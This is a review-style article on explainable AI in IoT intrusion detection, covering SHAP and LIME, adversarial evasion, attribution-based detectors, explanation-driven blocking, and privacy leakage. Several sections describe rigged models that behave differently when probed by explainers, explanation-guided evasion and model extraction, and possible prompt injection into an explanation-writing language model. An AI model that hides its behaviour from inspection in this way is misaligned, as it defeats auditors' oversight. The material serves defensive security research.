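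In a case study by Wei and colleagues, a detector flagged a network scan, and their explanation method picked out three protocols that devices use to find each other. This fits the attack, because a scanner tries many protocols in search of a weakness. An analyst who saw only a high score would have had to work this out from the raw traffic.

Explanations are meant to help analysts stop the attacks that a detector finds. An explanation calculated after the detector's decision can't change that decision, so it doesn't affect the detector's accuracy. Its benefit can be tested by comparing analysts who see explanations with analysts who see only alarms. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) involved analysts from a security operations centre, but their task was to verify the explanations, and an analyst can agree with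 an explanation without working any faster because of it.

A detector that raises many false alarms would be hard to use even if explanations made each alarm much faster to check. The earlier example, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, had about 10,000 alarms a day. If explanations cut the time per alarm from 30 seconds to 20, checking one day's alarms would still take about 56 hours.

### Finding a model's false shortcuts

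A model can score well on a dataset by relying on a pattern that will not hold in other data. In Ahsan and Liu's tests, SHAP showed that a detector relied on one such shortcut, the TCP checksum.

*Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models* (2026) looked for shortcuts in detectors built from two language models, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, which received each flow's statistics as text. The traffic came from software-defined networks, in which a central program controls how data travels, not specifically from IoT devices. The study used an attribution method called Integrated Gradients, which moves from a baseline input to the real one in small steps and adds up the slopes of the model's output along the way. DeBERTa relied on many timing and traffic-flow features, whereas RoBERTa depended more on a few strong cues, including the destination port.

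A port number is a risky cue because an attacker can often choose another. A model can rely on a sensible feature and still be easy to evade, so the attributions' agreement with established principles of intrusion detection is less reassuring than the paper suggests. Sending the same attacks to different ports would test this weakness directly. The attributions help by suggesting which of the 39 features, or the 741 pairs of features, to test first.

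Federated learning makes shortcuts harder to find, because many explanation methods need data that the server doesn't have. In *Federated Learning of Explainable AI(FedXAI) for deep learning-based intrusion detection* (2025), each client calculates SHAP values for its own model, and the server combines them without seeing any client's traffic. The combined values closely matched those that the server would have calculated with access to the data. The SHAP values describe the neural network that detects intrusions but aren't used in the detection itself.

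Developers who find a shortcut still have to remove the feature or collect better data, then retrain the model. Any improvement comes from the retrained model, which is best compared with the original. A fair test would use traffic from another network, because removing a shortcut may lower the score on the dataset that contained it.

### Spotting altered inputs by their attributions

An adversarial example may look ordinary and still produce an unusual explanation. Suppose a flow's features are all within their normal ranges, but the IDS classifies it as harmless mainly because of a feature that it normally ignores. A second detector that monitors the attributions could flag the flow.

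In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) calculated SHAP values for the inner layers of an image classifier and used them to train a second network to distinguish normal images from altered ones. The second network detected altered images with high accuracy, including some made with attack methods it had not been trained on. The study used two standard image datasets and did not test the method on network traffic.

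*TXAI-ADV* (2024) used SHAP in a study of altered IoT traffic, but in a different role. The researchers took harmless records from CICIoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from 105 IoT devices, and divided them into four parts. They left the first part unchanged and added random noise to the second, extreme values to the third and small disturbances to the fourth. Their best classifier, a neural network, identified the correct group 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. It identified every record with extreme values but only 85 per cent of those with small disturbances.

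That 96 per cent is weak evidence about evasion. The researchers didn't design the changes to fool any particular detector, and they altered harmless traffic, whereas an attacker needs to disguise malicious traffic. They used SHAP to analyse and select features, and the classifiers then did the detection. The paper reports no run without SHAP, so how much SHAP contributed to the 96 per cent is unknown.

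### The SHAP fingerprinting experiment

In the preprint *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) used the attributions themselves as input to a detector. They also used CICIoT2023, merging 15 of its files and grouping all attack types into one malicious class. They then trained an ordinary neural network to separate malicious flows from harmless ones. This network is the IDS that the attacker tries to fool.

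For each flow, a version of SHAP for neural networks produces one value for each of the 39 features. This list of 39 numbers is the fingerprint. The second detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It trains only on fingerprints of unaltered flows, so it should rebuild familiar patterns well and strange ones badly. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the original fingerprint z and the rebuilt one ẑ:

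error = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + (z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + (z₃₉ − ẑ₃₉)²

The detector flags a flow when this error exceeds 0.02. In a validation set, 99 per cent of unaltered flows stayed below that limit. In an example with only two features, the autoencoder might rebuild a fingerprint of 0.55 and 0.25 as 0.50 and 0.22. The error is 0.0025 + 0.0009 = 0.0034, so the flow passes. If it rebuilds an unfamiliar fingerprint of 0.10 and 0.45 as 0.25 and 0.30, the error is 0.045 and the detector flags the flow. Unlike Fidel and colleagues' detector, this one needs no altered examples for training.

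Sharma and colleagues altered flows with FGSM, its multi-step variant PGD, and DeepFool. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the boundary between two answers. For the linear detector with ten weights of size 0.5 and a score of 2.0, it would change each feature by 0.4, which brings the score to the alarm threshold of 0.

The table gives the errors for 10,000 unaltered flows and 10,000 altered by each method. The comparison model is an adversarially trained network.

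| Error | Fingerprint detector | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered flows flagged | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM flows missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD flows missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool flows missed | 96 | 3,351 |

These are excellent scores, and the attributions did change under attack. The time between packets ranked 33rd in importance for unaltered flows and 4th after PGD. However, the published attributions should be treated with some caution because the values for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features. The two methods change inputs differently, and the detector missed a different number of altered flows for each, so one set of values is probably a copying error.

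The paper does not make clear how much of the result comes from SHAP. It describes the comparison model in one place as trained on FGSM examples, and in another as an autoencoder trained only on clean data and its attributions. Neither description clearly matches a test of a plain detector, which would give the same autoencoder the 39 original features instead of their 39 SHAP values.

A detector might do well without SHAP values, because the attacks edit rows in a table and the paper describes no limits to keep those rows realistic. FGSM changes almost every feature, so an altered row could contain traces of several protocols that rarely appear together, and the detector could detect that combination.

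According to the paper's formula, the training fingerprints come only from malicious flows, so a "clean" flow is an undisguised attack. But to catch attacks that evade the IDS, the second detector has to check every flow the IDS passes, and most of those are harmless. Their fingerprints may differ from the training fingerprints as much as those of disguised attacks do. The paper doesn't report how many of the 10,000 unaltered test flows were attacks. If they all were, the false-alarm rate of 0.45 per cent doesn't apply to normal traffic. Even if it does apply, a network with a million harmless flows a day would have 4,500 false alarms a day.

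The attacker in this experiment had full knowledge of the IDS but did not attack the autoencoder. An adaptive attacker would look for a flow that the IDS classifies as harmless and that also keeps the fingerprint error below 0.02. Meeting both conditions is harder than meeting one, but Carlini and Wagner solved similar problems when they bypassed ten detectors of adversarial examples. The zero misses against PGD therefore don't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

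Detection depends more on the explanation here than in the other experiments because the second detector examines nothing else. That detector only raises an alarm, so another component would have to block the flow.

### Turning an explanation into a blocking rule

A firewall can't act on an alarm score of 0.9 until someone decides which traffic to block. Blocking everything from the warehouse's gateway would stop the camera upload, but also the temperature readings. An explanation can help narrow the blocking rule.

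In 2023, Wei and colleagues built a system that automatically converts explanations into firewall rules. It finds which recent packets influenced the alarm, because many detectors classify a packet partly by the packets before it. It then selects the most important features, handling related ones as a group, and uses them to fill in a rule. Each rule specifies the traffic it applies to, the action, a priority and a time limit. For a flood of connection requests from one computer, the rule blocks only connection requests from that computer to its target, but for a network scan it blocks the computer entirely, because the computer is probably infected.

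The explanation took less than 600 milliseconds in over 90 per cent of cases, and writing the rule took about 25 milliseconds on average. The camera upload sends 150 packets a second, so about 94 of its 300 packets would be sent during a 625-millisecond delay, even if the detector reacted to the first one. The researchers also used a computing cluster, which is much more powerful than a gateway.

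In this system, the detector finds the attack, the explanation determines what to block, and the firewall blocks it. Wei and colleagues compared their explanations with those of five other methods, including SHAP and LIME. They also compared their rules with those of an older system, FIRMA, by the tools and kinds of rule each supports. Neither comparison shows whether explanations protect better than simply blocking the source of every alarm for ten minutes. Testing this would require counting both the attacks stopped and the harmless traffic lost.

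*Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) derives rules from counterfactual explanations, which are altered versions of flagged flows that the model would have called normal. One might show that the upload would have passed at 90 packets a second. The method generates many of these explanations and uses decision trees to summarise them as general rules that a defence could apply. As with the firewall rules, the benefit depends on whether the rules block more attacks, or fewer harmless flows, than the detector's alarms alone would.

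### A proposed framework for blocking at the edge

*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) describes how a gateway could combine a learned detector, explanations and fast blocking. The gateway runs Linux, where eBPF and XDP allow small, checked programs to inspect packets as soon as they arrive. The program looks up each packet in a table and passes, drops or redirects it.

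The slower work runs in separate software, which groups packets into flows and uses a model to give each flow or device a risk score. A controller then weighs the score against written policies and the device's importance, and may update the table. The first malicious packets get through because blocking starts only after the update.

The risk score and the policy trigger the block and the table enforces it, so the explanation is optional and can arrive afterwards. If the camera starts to contact many unfamiliar addresses, the controller might limit its traffic for ten minutes. Meanwhile, SHAP or LIME could supply the reasons, and the software would turn them into a sentence about the camera's behaviour. An administrator could use that sentence to decide whether to extend, narrow or cancel the limit.

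The safeguards on blocking may matter more than the explanation. Every disruptive action has a time limit and leaves a record, and the controller can reverse it. Disrupting devices such as medical monitors and industrial controllers requires stronger evidence or a person's approval. In the warehouse, this could prevent a false alarm from cutting off the compressor. A gateway that automatically blocked every message that raised an alarm would have discarded most or all of the harmless readings in Ahsan and Liu's padded messages.

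Tolay measured none of this. The article is a design and research plan, with no chosen model or working explanation component. Tolay's earlier work tested blocking on a Raspberry Pi, but it used a simple limit on traffic rates, without AI or explanations.

The plan includes versions of the system with and without explanations, as well as one that uses fixed thresholds instead of a learned model. The other work mostly lacks this kind of comparison. However, the plan's main measurements for the explanation component are delay, queues and use of computing resources, which would show how much load explanations add to the gateway. To find out whether explanations help, the experiment would also have to record how often administrators cancel a mistaken block, or keep a correct one, with and without an explanation.

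## Can the explanations themselves be wrong, manipulated or misused?

An administrator who cancels a block because of an explanation assumes that the explanation is right. It can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with anything. Some of the altered copies that SHAP and LIME run through a detector describe traffic that no network could carry.

### Explanations based on impossible traffic

Suppose the warehouse's IDS gives a high alarm score to any flow that has a TCP flag but doesn't use TCP. No real flow has that combination, so this never affects a real alarm. But LIME's copies may have it, and their high scores would make the protocol or the flag look important in the explanation. The analyst would then investigate features that had nothing to do with the alarm.

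El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how much this matters. They used neural network, random forest and XGBoost detectors on four public network datasets, none specific to IoT. They set rules that every record must obey. For example, a flow can't have a negative duration, and its largest packet can't be smaller than its average packet. Their version of LIME draws protocols and other discrete values from the training data, shifts the continuous values, and repairs any copy that breaks a rule before the detector scores it.

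They also proved that if two detectors give the same answers on every record that obeys the rules, an explainer that queries only such records must explain both in the same way. Without the rules, an explainer may query impossible records and give different explanations for two detectors that would behave identically on real traffic.

To test repeatability, the researchers ran each explainer several times on the same input and compared the lists of top features:

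overlap = (features in both lists) / (features in either list)

Two lists of ten that share seven features score 7/13, or about 0.54. Standard LIME scored a perfect 1 in six of the 12 combinations of dataset and detector. In those six, the rule-following version scored between 0.39 and 0.86, averaging 0.575. An analyst who ran standard LIME twice and got the same list might think the list was reliable, even though it depended on how LIME made its copies.

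The lower score doesn't show that the rule-following version is better or worse, because a method can give the same explanation every time and still be wrong. These six combinations are also the ones where standard LIME had the maximum score, so the rule-following version could only tie or score lower. Because that version changes both the sampling and the repair, the result doesn't show which of them made the lists vary.

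The researchers also tested whether the features that LIME ranks highly matter to the detector. They replaced top-ranked features with their average values and calculated the correlation between each feature's importance and the effect on the detector's score. A positive correlation suggests that the explanation is faithful to the detector, and a negative one suggests the opposite. The sign changed in five of the 12 comparisons between the two versions of LIME, including all four with neural networks, where the average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07. Two analysts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about LIME just because they generated its copies differently. But the test has the same weakness as LIME, because putting an average value into a record can also produce an impossible record. El-Mahmoud and colleagues plan to count how often that happens.

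Different explainers also give different results. For one neural network, the correlation between LIME's and SHAP's feature rankings was −0.137, slightly below the zero expected from unrelated rankings. Neither ranking is necessarily wrong, but an analyst who sees only one won't know that the other differs.

The same repair rules show how much some attacks depend on impossible records. El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered flows with FGSM and PGD, changing each feature by up to a tenth of its range, and then repaired the results. Repair cut the success rate from 63.7 to 51.5 per cent for FGSM and from 74.6 to 58.8 per cent for PGD. Both methods generated their changes without using the rules. An attacker who searched only among valid records would probably do better than the repaired attacks, but the audit leaves that test to future work. Even if a record obeys every rule, there may be no real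 sequence of packets that would produce it.

Following the rules had mixed effects on the explanations. The rule-following version of LIME was better at finding an altered feature, ranking it first 15.2 per cent of the time compared with 6.4 per cent for the standard version. However, explanations from the rule-following versions of both LIME and SHAP changed more than the standard ones when the researchers attacked and repaired the input. Rule-following LIME also took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, so explaining 10,000 alarms would take nearly five hours, which is practical for a review the next day but slow for an attack in progress.

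### A model that behaves well only when tested

A dishonest supplier can exploit the difference between real inputs and an explainer's copies. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020, and Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated part of their work. In the scenario, a company wants to deploy a biased model that a regulator will examine with LIME or SHAP. The company combines the biased model f with a harmless one, g:

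e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and g(x) if x looks like an explainer's copy

A separate classifier distinguishes real people's data from the explainer's queries. It sends the real data to a biased model and most of the queries to a harmless one, so the explanation mainly describes a model that makes no real decisions.

Chauhan and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a US dataset for predicting who will commit another crime. The explanations correctly identified race as the most important feature of the openly biased model, but attributed the combined model's predictions to unrelated features. The deception depended on how well the separate classifier recognised the copies, measured by an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. LIME failed abruptly once the score reached about 0.75, while SHAP began to fail at about 0.5, but more gradually.

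These experiments didn't involve network traffic, but an IDS supplier could try the same trick. Suppose the warehouse's detector ignores any traffic sent to the supplier's own servers. A buyer who examined the detector with SHAP might see a sensible list of packet rates and sizes, with no sign of the exception. This would be harder for an outside intruder, who would first have to replace the model.

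SHLIME tries to combine the strengths of the two explainers by multiplying each feature's LIME and SHAP scores. It identified the biased feature more than 80 per cent of the time until the copy-recognising classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.75, after which its success rate declined gradually. This improves on either method alone, but Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME only against classifiers built to recognise LIME's or SHAP's copies. They acknowledge that they didn't build one for SHLIME itself, so nobody knows how it would perform against an adaptive attack.

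Multiplying LIME and SHAP scores can also distort a good explanation. Chauhan and colleagues treat SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but a feature that lowers an alarm score has a negative value. If LIME gives such a feature −0.2 and SHAP gives it −0.3, the product is +0.06, so the feature appears to have raised the alarm score. In the earlier example, where LIME scored packet rate at zero and SHAP scored it high, the product is zero, so packet rate would disappear from the explanation even though it caused the alarm.

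Making the copies obey protocol rules might be a better defence, because a rigged model would be less able to detect them. The audit's proof shows that a model rigged to give misleading outputs only on impossible records can't distort the results of an explainer that never uses such records. But a valid record can still look unusual, such as a temperature reading that takes ten hours to send, and a model could be rigged to give misleading outputs on records like that. El-Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test attacks aimed at explanations.

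A buyer can also test the detector without an explainer. The deception works only if the model behaves on real inputs as it was built to, so the buyer could copy stolen footage to the supplier's address on a test network and see whether the alarm sounds. However, the buyer would have to suspect an exception for that address before thinking of the test.

### Explanations of attacked inputs

Someone who alters traffic to evade an IDS may also change the system's explanations as a side effect. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a preprint whose peer-reviewed version appeared in *Sensors*, tested this with the DeepFool attack on three IoT datasets. One of them, N-BaIoT, contains traffic from nine commercial devices infected with botnet software. For 100 records from each dataset, the researchers listed the ten most important features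 before and after the attack. The table shows the average share of the original ten features that were still on the list afterward.

| Dataset | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | 80% | 85% |
| BoT-IoT | 45% | 85% |
| N-BaIoT | 32% | 43% |

LIME looks more robust on all three, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. If an attack changes the detector's answer from "malicious" to "harmless", the reasons for the answer have changed, so a good explanation should change too. On Edge-IIoTset, the attack rarely changed the answer, so the high figures there are weak evidence of how explanations behave when an attack succeeds.

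The rows are also hard to compare because the overlap expected by chance depends on how many features a dataset has. Two random lists of ten features would share less than one on average in N-BaIoT, which has 115 features, but five in a dataset with 20.

The researchers then added an irrelevant feature to the data before training the detectors. After the attack, LIME ranked this feature highly on all three datasets, and first on BoT-IoT. SHAP was less affected. This is probably a failure of LIME, but a detector trained on the extra feature may have learned to use it, in which case LIME would be right to report it. Changing only that feature and checking whether the detector's score moved would show whether the detector used it. The preprint also doesn't report how often the problem occurred.

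SHAP's top features were more likely than LIME's to include one that DeepFool had changed, and the preprint takes this as evidence that SHAP finds the real causes of a decision. The test is lenient, because a single match is enough and even a tiny change counts. The preprint suggests SHAP for understanding an attack and LIME for stable rankings. This evidence supports SHAP only modestly, and LIME's stability is useful only if someone needs a ranking that stays the same when the detector's decision changes.

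DeepFool is designed to change the detector's output, not the explanation. A different attacker might let the detector raise the alarm but try to mislead the analyst about its cause. These figures don't measure how SHAP or LIME would perform against that attack.

### What an accurate explanation gives an attacker

*Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for Industry 5.0 and Adversarial XAI* (2025) reviews 135 studies and treats explanations as both a help to defenders and a weakness attackers can exploit. Only 23 of the studies used data from industrial systems, so the evidence for factories is thinner than it first appears. Of the rest, 78 used general benchmarks and 34 developed basic techniques.

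An attacker can use an explanation to find which features are worth changing. Changing one or two is less likely to break the attack than changing dozens. *Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* (2025) tested the idea on a real network instead of editing rows in a table. An earlier version of the attack, which assumed full knowledge of the detector, hid 95.7 per cent of altered password-guessing attacks and all altered attacks that inject scripts into web pages. However, the researchers tried it with only one training dataset. The newer version also achieved high evasion rates without needing the detector's internal details, and the altered traffic still did what the attacker wanted.

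In the newer version, the attacker calculates the explanations from the detector's outputs. Hiding the defender's explanations would therefore not stop the attack, though preventing outsiders from querying the detector would make it harder.

Explanations can also speed up model extraction. For the linear detector described earlier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, so a service that returned one gradient as an explanation would reveal them all. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one of them, Milli and colleagues built a copy of a small image classifier that was 95 per cent accurate after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned ordinary answers. A query limit that seems strict for a service that returns only predictions may be far too high for one that also returns explanations.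 However, an attack that used LIME and SHAP to copy models gained little from explanations of individual pixels.

Explanations can reveal training data as well. Oksuz and colleagues measure this by comparing the same attack with and without the explanation:

extra leakage = success with the explanation − success without it

Counterfactual explanations increased privacy leakage in an experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues on EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Membership inference was 58 per cent accurate without explanations and 77 per cent accurate when the attacker also saw the counterfactual explanations.

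Pawelczyk and colleagues found that an attack using counterfactual explanations identified 5.1 per cent of the people in one set of credit records while wrongly identifying 1 per cent of those outside it, but the attack did little better than guessing on several other combinations of data and method. Many studies improve the attack and add explanations at the same time, so they can't show how much of the result is due to the explanations.

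The person at risk may not even be in the training data. In a linear model with exact SHAP values,

SHAP value = weight × (this reading − average reading)

An explanation can reveal the patient data behind it. Suppose a heart monitor's alarm model gives heart rate a weight of 0.02 and the average rate is 70 beats a minute. If the explanation of an alarm gives heart rate a SHAP value of 0.6, the patient's rate was 70 + 0.6/0.02 = 100. Toma and Kikuchi proved that inputs can be recovered exactly in this way for linear regression. With more complex models or approximate SHAP values, an attacker usually has to estimate the reading. Still, a hospital that emails an alarm's explanation to a maintenance contractor may be sending patient data without realising it. *Explanations Leak* (2026) adds that leakage can make the model itself more likely to count as personal data under EU data protection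 law.

### Limiting what explanations reveal

The simplest defense is to restrict who sees explanations. Security staff could see the full SHAP values while contractors see only the alarm, and the company could delete old reports. This addresses the emailed hospital report, but it doesn't stop attackers from calculating explanations themselves. Oksuz and colleagues also classify access control as a proposal that nobody has validated against these attacks. It is still worth doing because it requires few resources and leaves the analyst's explanations intact.

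Changing the explanations has been tested more thoroughly. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tried limiting extreme scores, hiding some scores and adding noise, across 15 explanation methods. These changes cut leakage of information about training data by 46.5 to 95 per cent, and made the explanations at most 3.3 per cent less useful on average. The tests used photographs, including some of traffic signs, so they don't show how well the changes would work for network traffic or medical sensors.

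Noise also protects less when an attacker can request the same explanation repeatedly. If the service adds new noise each time, averaging 100 answers reduces the noise to about a tenth. The service could prevent this by storing the first answer and returning it whenever the request is repeated, but an attacker could still try slightly different inputs. Noise that protects training data may also not stop an attacker from copying the model. In a test that Oksuz and colleagues describe, small changes to the explanations altered a copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

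Protecting only a model's predictions isn't enough either. A defence called MemGuard disguises the model's confidence scores, but attacks that also used explanations could still distinguish records in the training data from other records. Given one of each, the attacks would correctly rank the training record as the more likely member 87 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

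Differential privacy is the only one of these defenses with a mathematical guarantee. If the company trains a model with it, the guarantee for the training records also applies to any explanation calculated from the model alone. An explainer such as SHAP may also use a background sample of private records, which needs separate protection. The guarantee doesn't cover the patient whose new reading appears in the explanation. Strong privacy settings can also make the predictions and explanations worse.

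The choice of explainer also affects privacy risk. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that methods such as LIME and SHAP, which query the model with altered inputs, are relatively resistant to membership inference because those inputs are unlike real data. The same unrealistic inputs can make the explanations less faithful. A rule-following version of LIME might therefore leak more than the standard one, but El-Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure leakage. Oksuz and colleagues warn against assuming that better explanations always leak more, because an attacker can't always use the extra detail.

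A company can take advantage of that by giving each reader only the detail they need. An analyst comparing two alarms may need exact SHAP values, but a nurse may only need to know that heart rate was the main reason for an alarm. Without the number 0.6, the calculation that recovered the patient's heart rate isn't possible.

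## How far do tested explainable defences cover the known risks?

Companies accept the risks of explanations, such as leaking a patient's heart rate, partly because they expect explanations to make their systems safer. For most of the six attack classes, there is little evidence that explanations do this.

### Coverage by attack class

The table shows, for each class, whether researchers have built a defence that relies on explanations, and whether they have tested one against an adaptive attack, on the small computers that IoT systems use, or with security analysts. "None found" means neither the experiments described earlier nor the reviews of explainable intrusion detection contain an example. Such work may still exist, because the reviews searched for intrusion detectors in general, not for defences against each class.

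| Attack class | Defence that relies on explanations | Adaptive attack | Device hardware | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device compromise | Explained alarms; blocking rules based on explanations | None found | A few detectors | Analysts checked explanations; no test of their decisions found |
| Evasion | Attribution fingerprinting; a SHAP-based credibility check | None found | None found | None found |
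| Poisoning | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Model extraction | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Inference attack | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Prompt injection | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The row for device compromise is the fullest because most of the research concerns intrusion detection. Even for this risk, explanations help only after an intruder has got in. If an intruder logs in with the gateway's factory password, an explained alarm might help an analyst notice the camera upload sooner, but changing the password beforehand would have prevented the login.

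The fingerprint detector made few errors, but none of the attacks in that experiment was designed to evade it. Varol and Karakaya (2026), in *Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Environments*, review 48 detectors and describe another defence, by Wali, Farrukh and Khan, which combines a random forest with a module that uses SHAP to judge whether the forest's answers are credible. Its designers tested it with HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only a detector's final answers, and ZOO, which estimates slopes from confidence scores. The evasion rate was between 1.9 and 6.4 per cent, depending on the attack and the dataset. But these are general-purpose attacks, and Varol and Karakaya list white-box testing as a gap. The system also has other components, including a language model that examines packet contents, so the low rates may not be due to SHAP.

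FORT-IDS, another detector in the review, combines SHAP, LIME and adversarial training, and was tested on a Raspberry Pi. SHAP and LIME only explain its outputs. Its defence is adversarial training, and the system was still vulnerable to DeepFool.

SHAP explains one input at a time, so whoever examines a model would have to find a backdoor's trigger before SHAP could highlight it. If the warehouse's forecasting model goes wrong only when a humidity sensor reads exactly 61.7 per cent, SHAP should give that reading a large value, but explanations of ordinary readings are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

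Explanations mostly help the attacker in model extraction and inference attacks, because each query reveals more. The changes that *DeepLeak* tested make explanations safer to release, but they only reduce a risk that the explanations created.

Most of these detectors don't cover prompt injection, because they monitor network traffic and would treat a malicious delivery note as an ordinary document. One system in Varol and Karakaya's review, EADL-IDS, uses a language model to write its explanations. If that model's input includes text that an attacker can influence, such as a device's name, the system could itself be open to prompt injection.

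### How researchers check their explanations

In *Performance Analysis of Explainable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Networks*, Ogunseyi, Thiyagarajan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 129 studies from 2018 to May 2025 and sorted them into five levels by how each study's researchers had evaluated their explanations.

| How the researchers evaluated their explanations | Studies |
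|---|---|
| No evaluation | 7 |
| Their own inspection and judgement | 117 |
| Measurements, such as stability or faithfulness to the model | 5 |
| A controlled test with analysts or other experts | 0 |
| A test in a real task | 0 |

The review's finding that 94.6 per cent of the studies included some evaluation is therefore of limited reassurance. In nearly all of them, the researchers looked at the features that SHAP or LIME had ranked highly and judged them plausible. A researcher who expects packet rate to matter in a flooding attack will probably accept an explanation that includes it, even if the detector didn't rely on it.

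Varol and Karakaya's review is more recent, covering studies from 2024 to April 2026, and its figures are a little better. Of its 48 detectors, 44 offer explanations, and the review records some validation for ten of those. It lists an expert evaluation for one of the ten, a detector for medical devices. For the others, it mostly lists checks of whether the explanations were stable or consistent.

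Varol and Karakaya also score each study out of nine. Their published rule awards the validation point for checks by experts or other people, but all ten studies received it. A detector called HEAD scored nine out of nine with checks of stability and consistency. No part of the score covers adaptive attacks, so a detector can earn full marks without anyone having tried to defeat it.

The review may also have missed relevant work. Of the 439 papers left after the first screening, it excluded 391 because their journals were not in the top half of a citation ranking. This rule excludes papers from security conferences, where research on adaptive attacks often appears.

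Nine of the 48 studies received the point for testing on a device. One of the nine detectors offers no explanations, and another lists a server with a powerful graphics processor as its hardware. Of the remaining seven, one relied largely on simulation. The review gives explanation times for two of the seven. ADEPT, a flood detector for consumer devices, could classify 1,775 samples a second but took 139 seconds to explain 1,000 with SHAP. HED-ID took 3 to 4 milliseconds per explanation, or 3 to 4 seconds for 1,000.

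HEAD instead uses SHAP to find parts of the detector's neural network that contribute little. Removing them makes the detector faster but not more resistant to attack. This can be done before the detector is installed on the device, so the device doesn't have to calculate those SHAP values while monitoring traffic.

### The argument from trust

Many authors justify explanations by arguing that people won't use a system they don't trust. *Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for Industry 5.0 and Adversarial XAI* says that security professionals are reluctant to adopt opaque models and that this reluctance has sped up research on explanations. *Explainable AI in IoT* (2025), a survey in the journal *Electronics*, calls explainable AI a cornerstone of trustworthy IoT. Its examples include a clinician who can't act on a warning about a patient's sleep without knowing the reason for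 it, and an engineer who needs to know which sensor stopped a conveyor belt.

Those are good reasons to want an explanation, but they concern how people use a detector rather than how well it protects the system. The IDS will catch the same number of intruders even if the warehouse's staff trust it more. Their trust is useful only if the detector is reliable, and the rigged models showed that a sensible-looking explanation can hide a bad detector.

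The survey partly acknowledges this when it warns of "checkbox compliance", in which a company satisfies the rules with superficial explanations. For example, a chart might give traffic volume as the reason for an alarm without showing which packet sizes or protocols were involved. The survey is less careful about privacy, listing LIME both among the methods that expose a model to membership inference and among those that resist it.

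Explanations also take computing time. In *Next-Gen Explainable AI (XAI) for Federated and Distributed Internet of Things Systems*, a survey in *Future Internet*, Karras, Giannaros and colleagues (2026) find that researchers often run demanding explanation methods on small devices without accounting for delay, memory or energy. They propose ways to measure these demands, including one that compares the memory an explanation needs with what the device has.

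Their search required each paper to mention smart cities, smart agriculture or federated learning, so it could easily have missed work on factories, homes and hospitals. But Ogunseyi and colleagues, who searched for intrusion detectors, found much the same. Only 12 of their 129 studies reported a measure of efficiency, such as delay or memory, and only one gave a figure for energy. Another 21 raised concerns about the resources explanations use, but none compared a detector's speed with and without them.

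### What explanations cost on CICIoT2023

Tolay (2026) made that comparison in an August preprint, *Beyond Detection Accuracy*. Tolay, who also proposed the framework for blocking at the edge, timed SHAP explanations, tested their stability and estimated how much work a system could save by explaining only some flows.

The data came from CICIoT2023, which has 46.8 million rows and 39 features. Because 54.8 per cent of the rows are duplicates, a model tested on a random split can score well by memorising its training data. Tolay also found 533,528 sets of feature values that had more than one label. Of these, 905 appeared both as harmless traffic and as an attack, so no detector that uses only these 39 features could classify every copy correctly. After removing the conflicting rows and the duplicates, Tolay had 20.6 million rows left, none of which appeared in both training and test data.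 The fingerprint detector used the same dataset, so its results should be checked for the same problems.

About 95 per cent of the test flows left after removing duplicates were attacks, so the data still did not resemble an ordinary network. This imbalance makes the F1 score a poor guide. A simple linear model scored 0.898, but a program that labelled every flow an attack would have scored about 0.973.

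The three tree-based models did much better than the linear one, as the table shows. The detection rates come from a test set in which half the flows were attacks. Overlap is the measure used earlier, where 1 means identical lists.

| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 97.2% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.97% | 0.23% | 0.46% |
| Time to classify 5,000 flows | 0.0004 s | 0.025 s | 0.004 s |
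| Time to explain 5,000 flows | 5.6 s | 701 s | 1.5 s |
| Average overlap of top five features after a small change | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The random forest and XGBoost are almost equally good at catching attacks, yet explaining the forest's answers took 476 times as long. Tolay used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models that avoids testing every group of features. Its running time grows roughly as

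number of trees × leaves per tree × depth²

The forest had 150 trees up to 20 levels deep, and XGBoost had 300 trees up to 8 levels deep. Multiplying the number of trees by the square of the maximum depth gives 60,000 for the forest and 19,200 for XGBoost, a ratio of only about 3. The rest of the difference must come from the number of leaves, which can be far larger in a deep tree, and probably from differences in the software.

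All these times come from a Windows computer with ten processor cores and 32 GB of memory. A gateway would probably be slower, and Tolay warns against treating the results as evidence that the models would run well on one. Each time for 5,000 explanations is also a single measurement.

### Explaining only some flows

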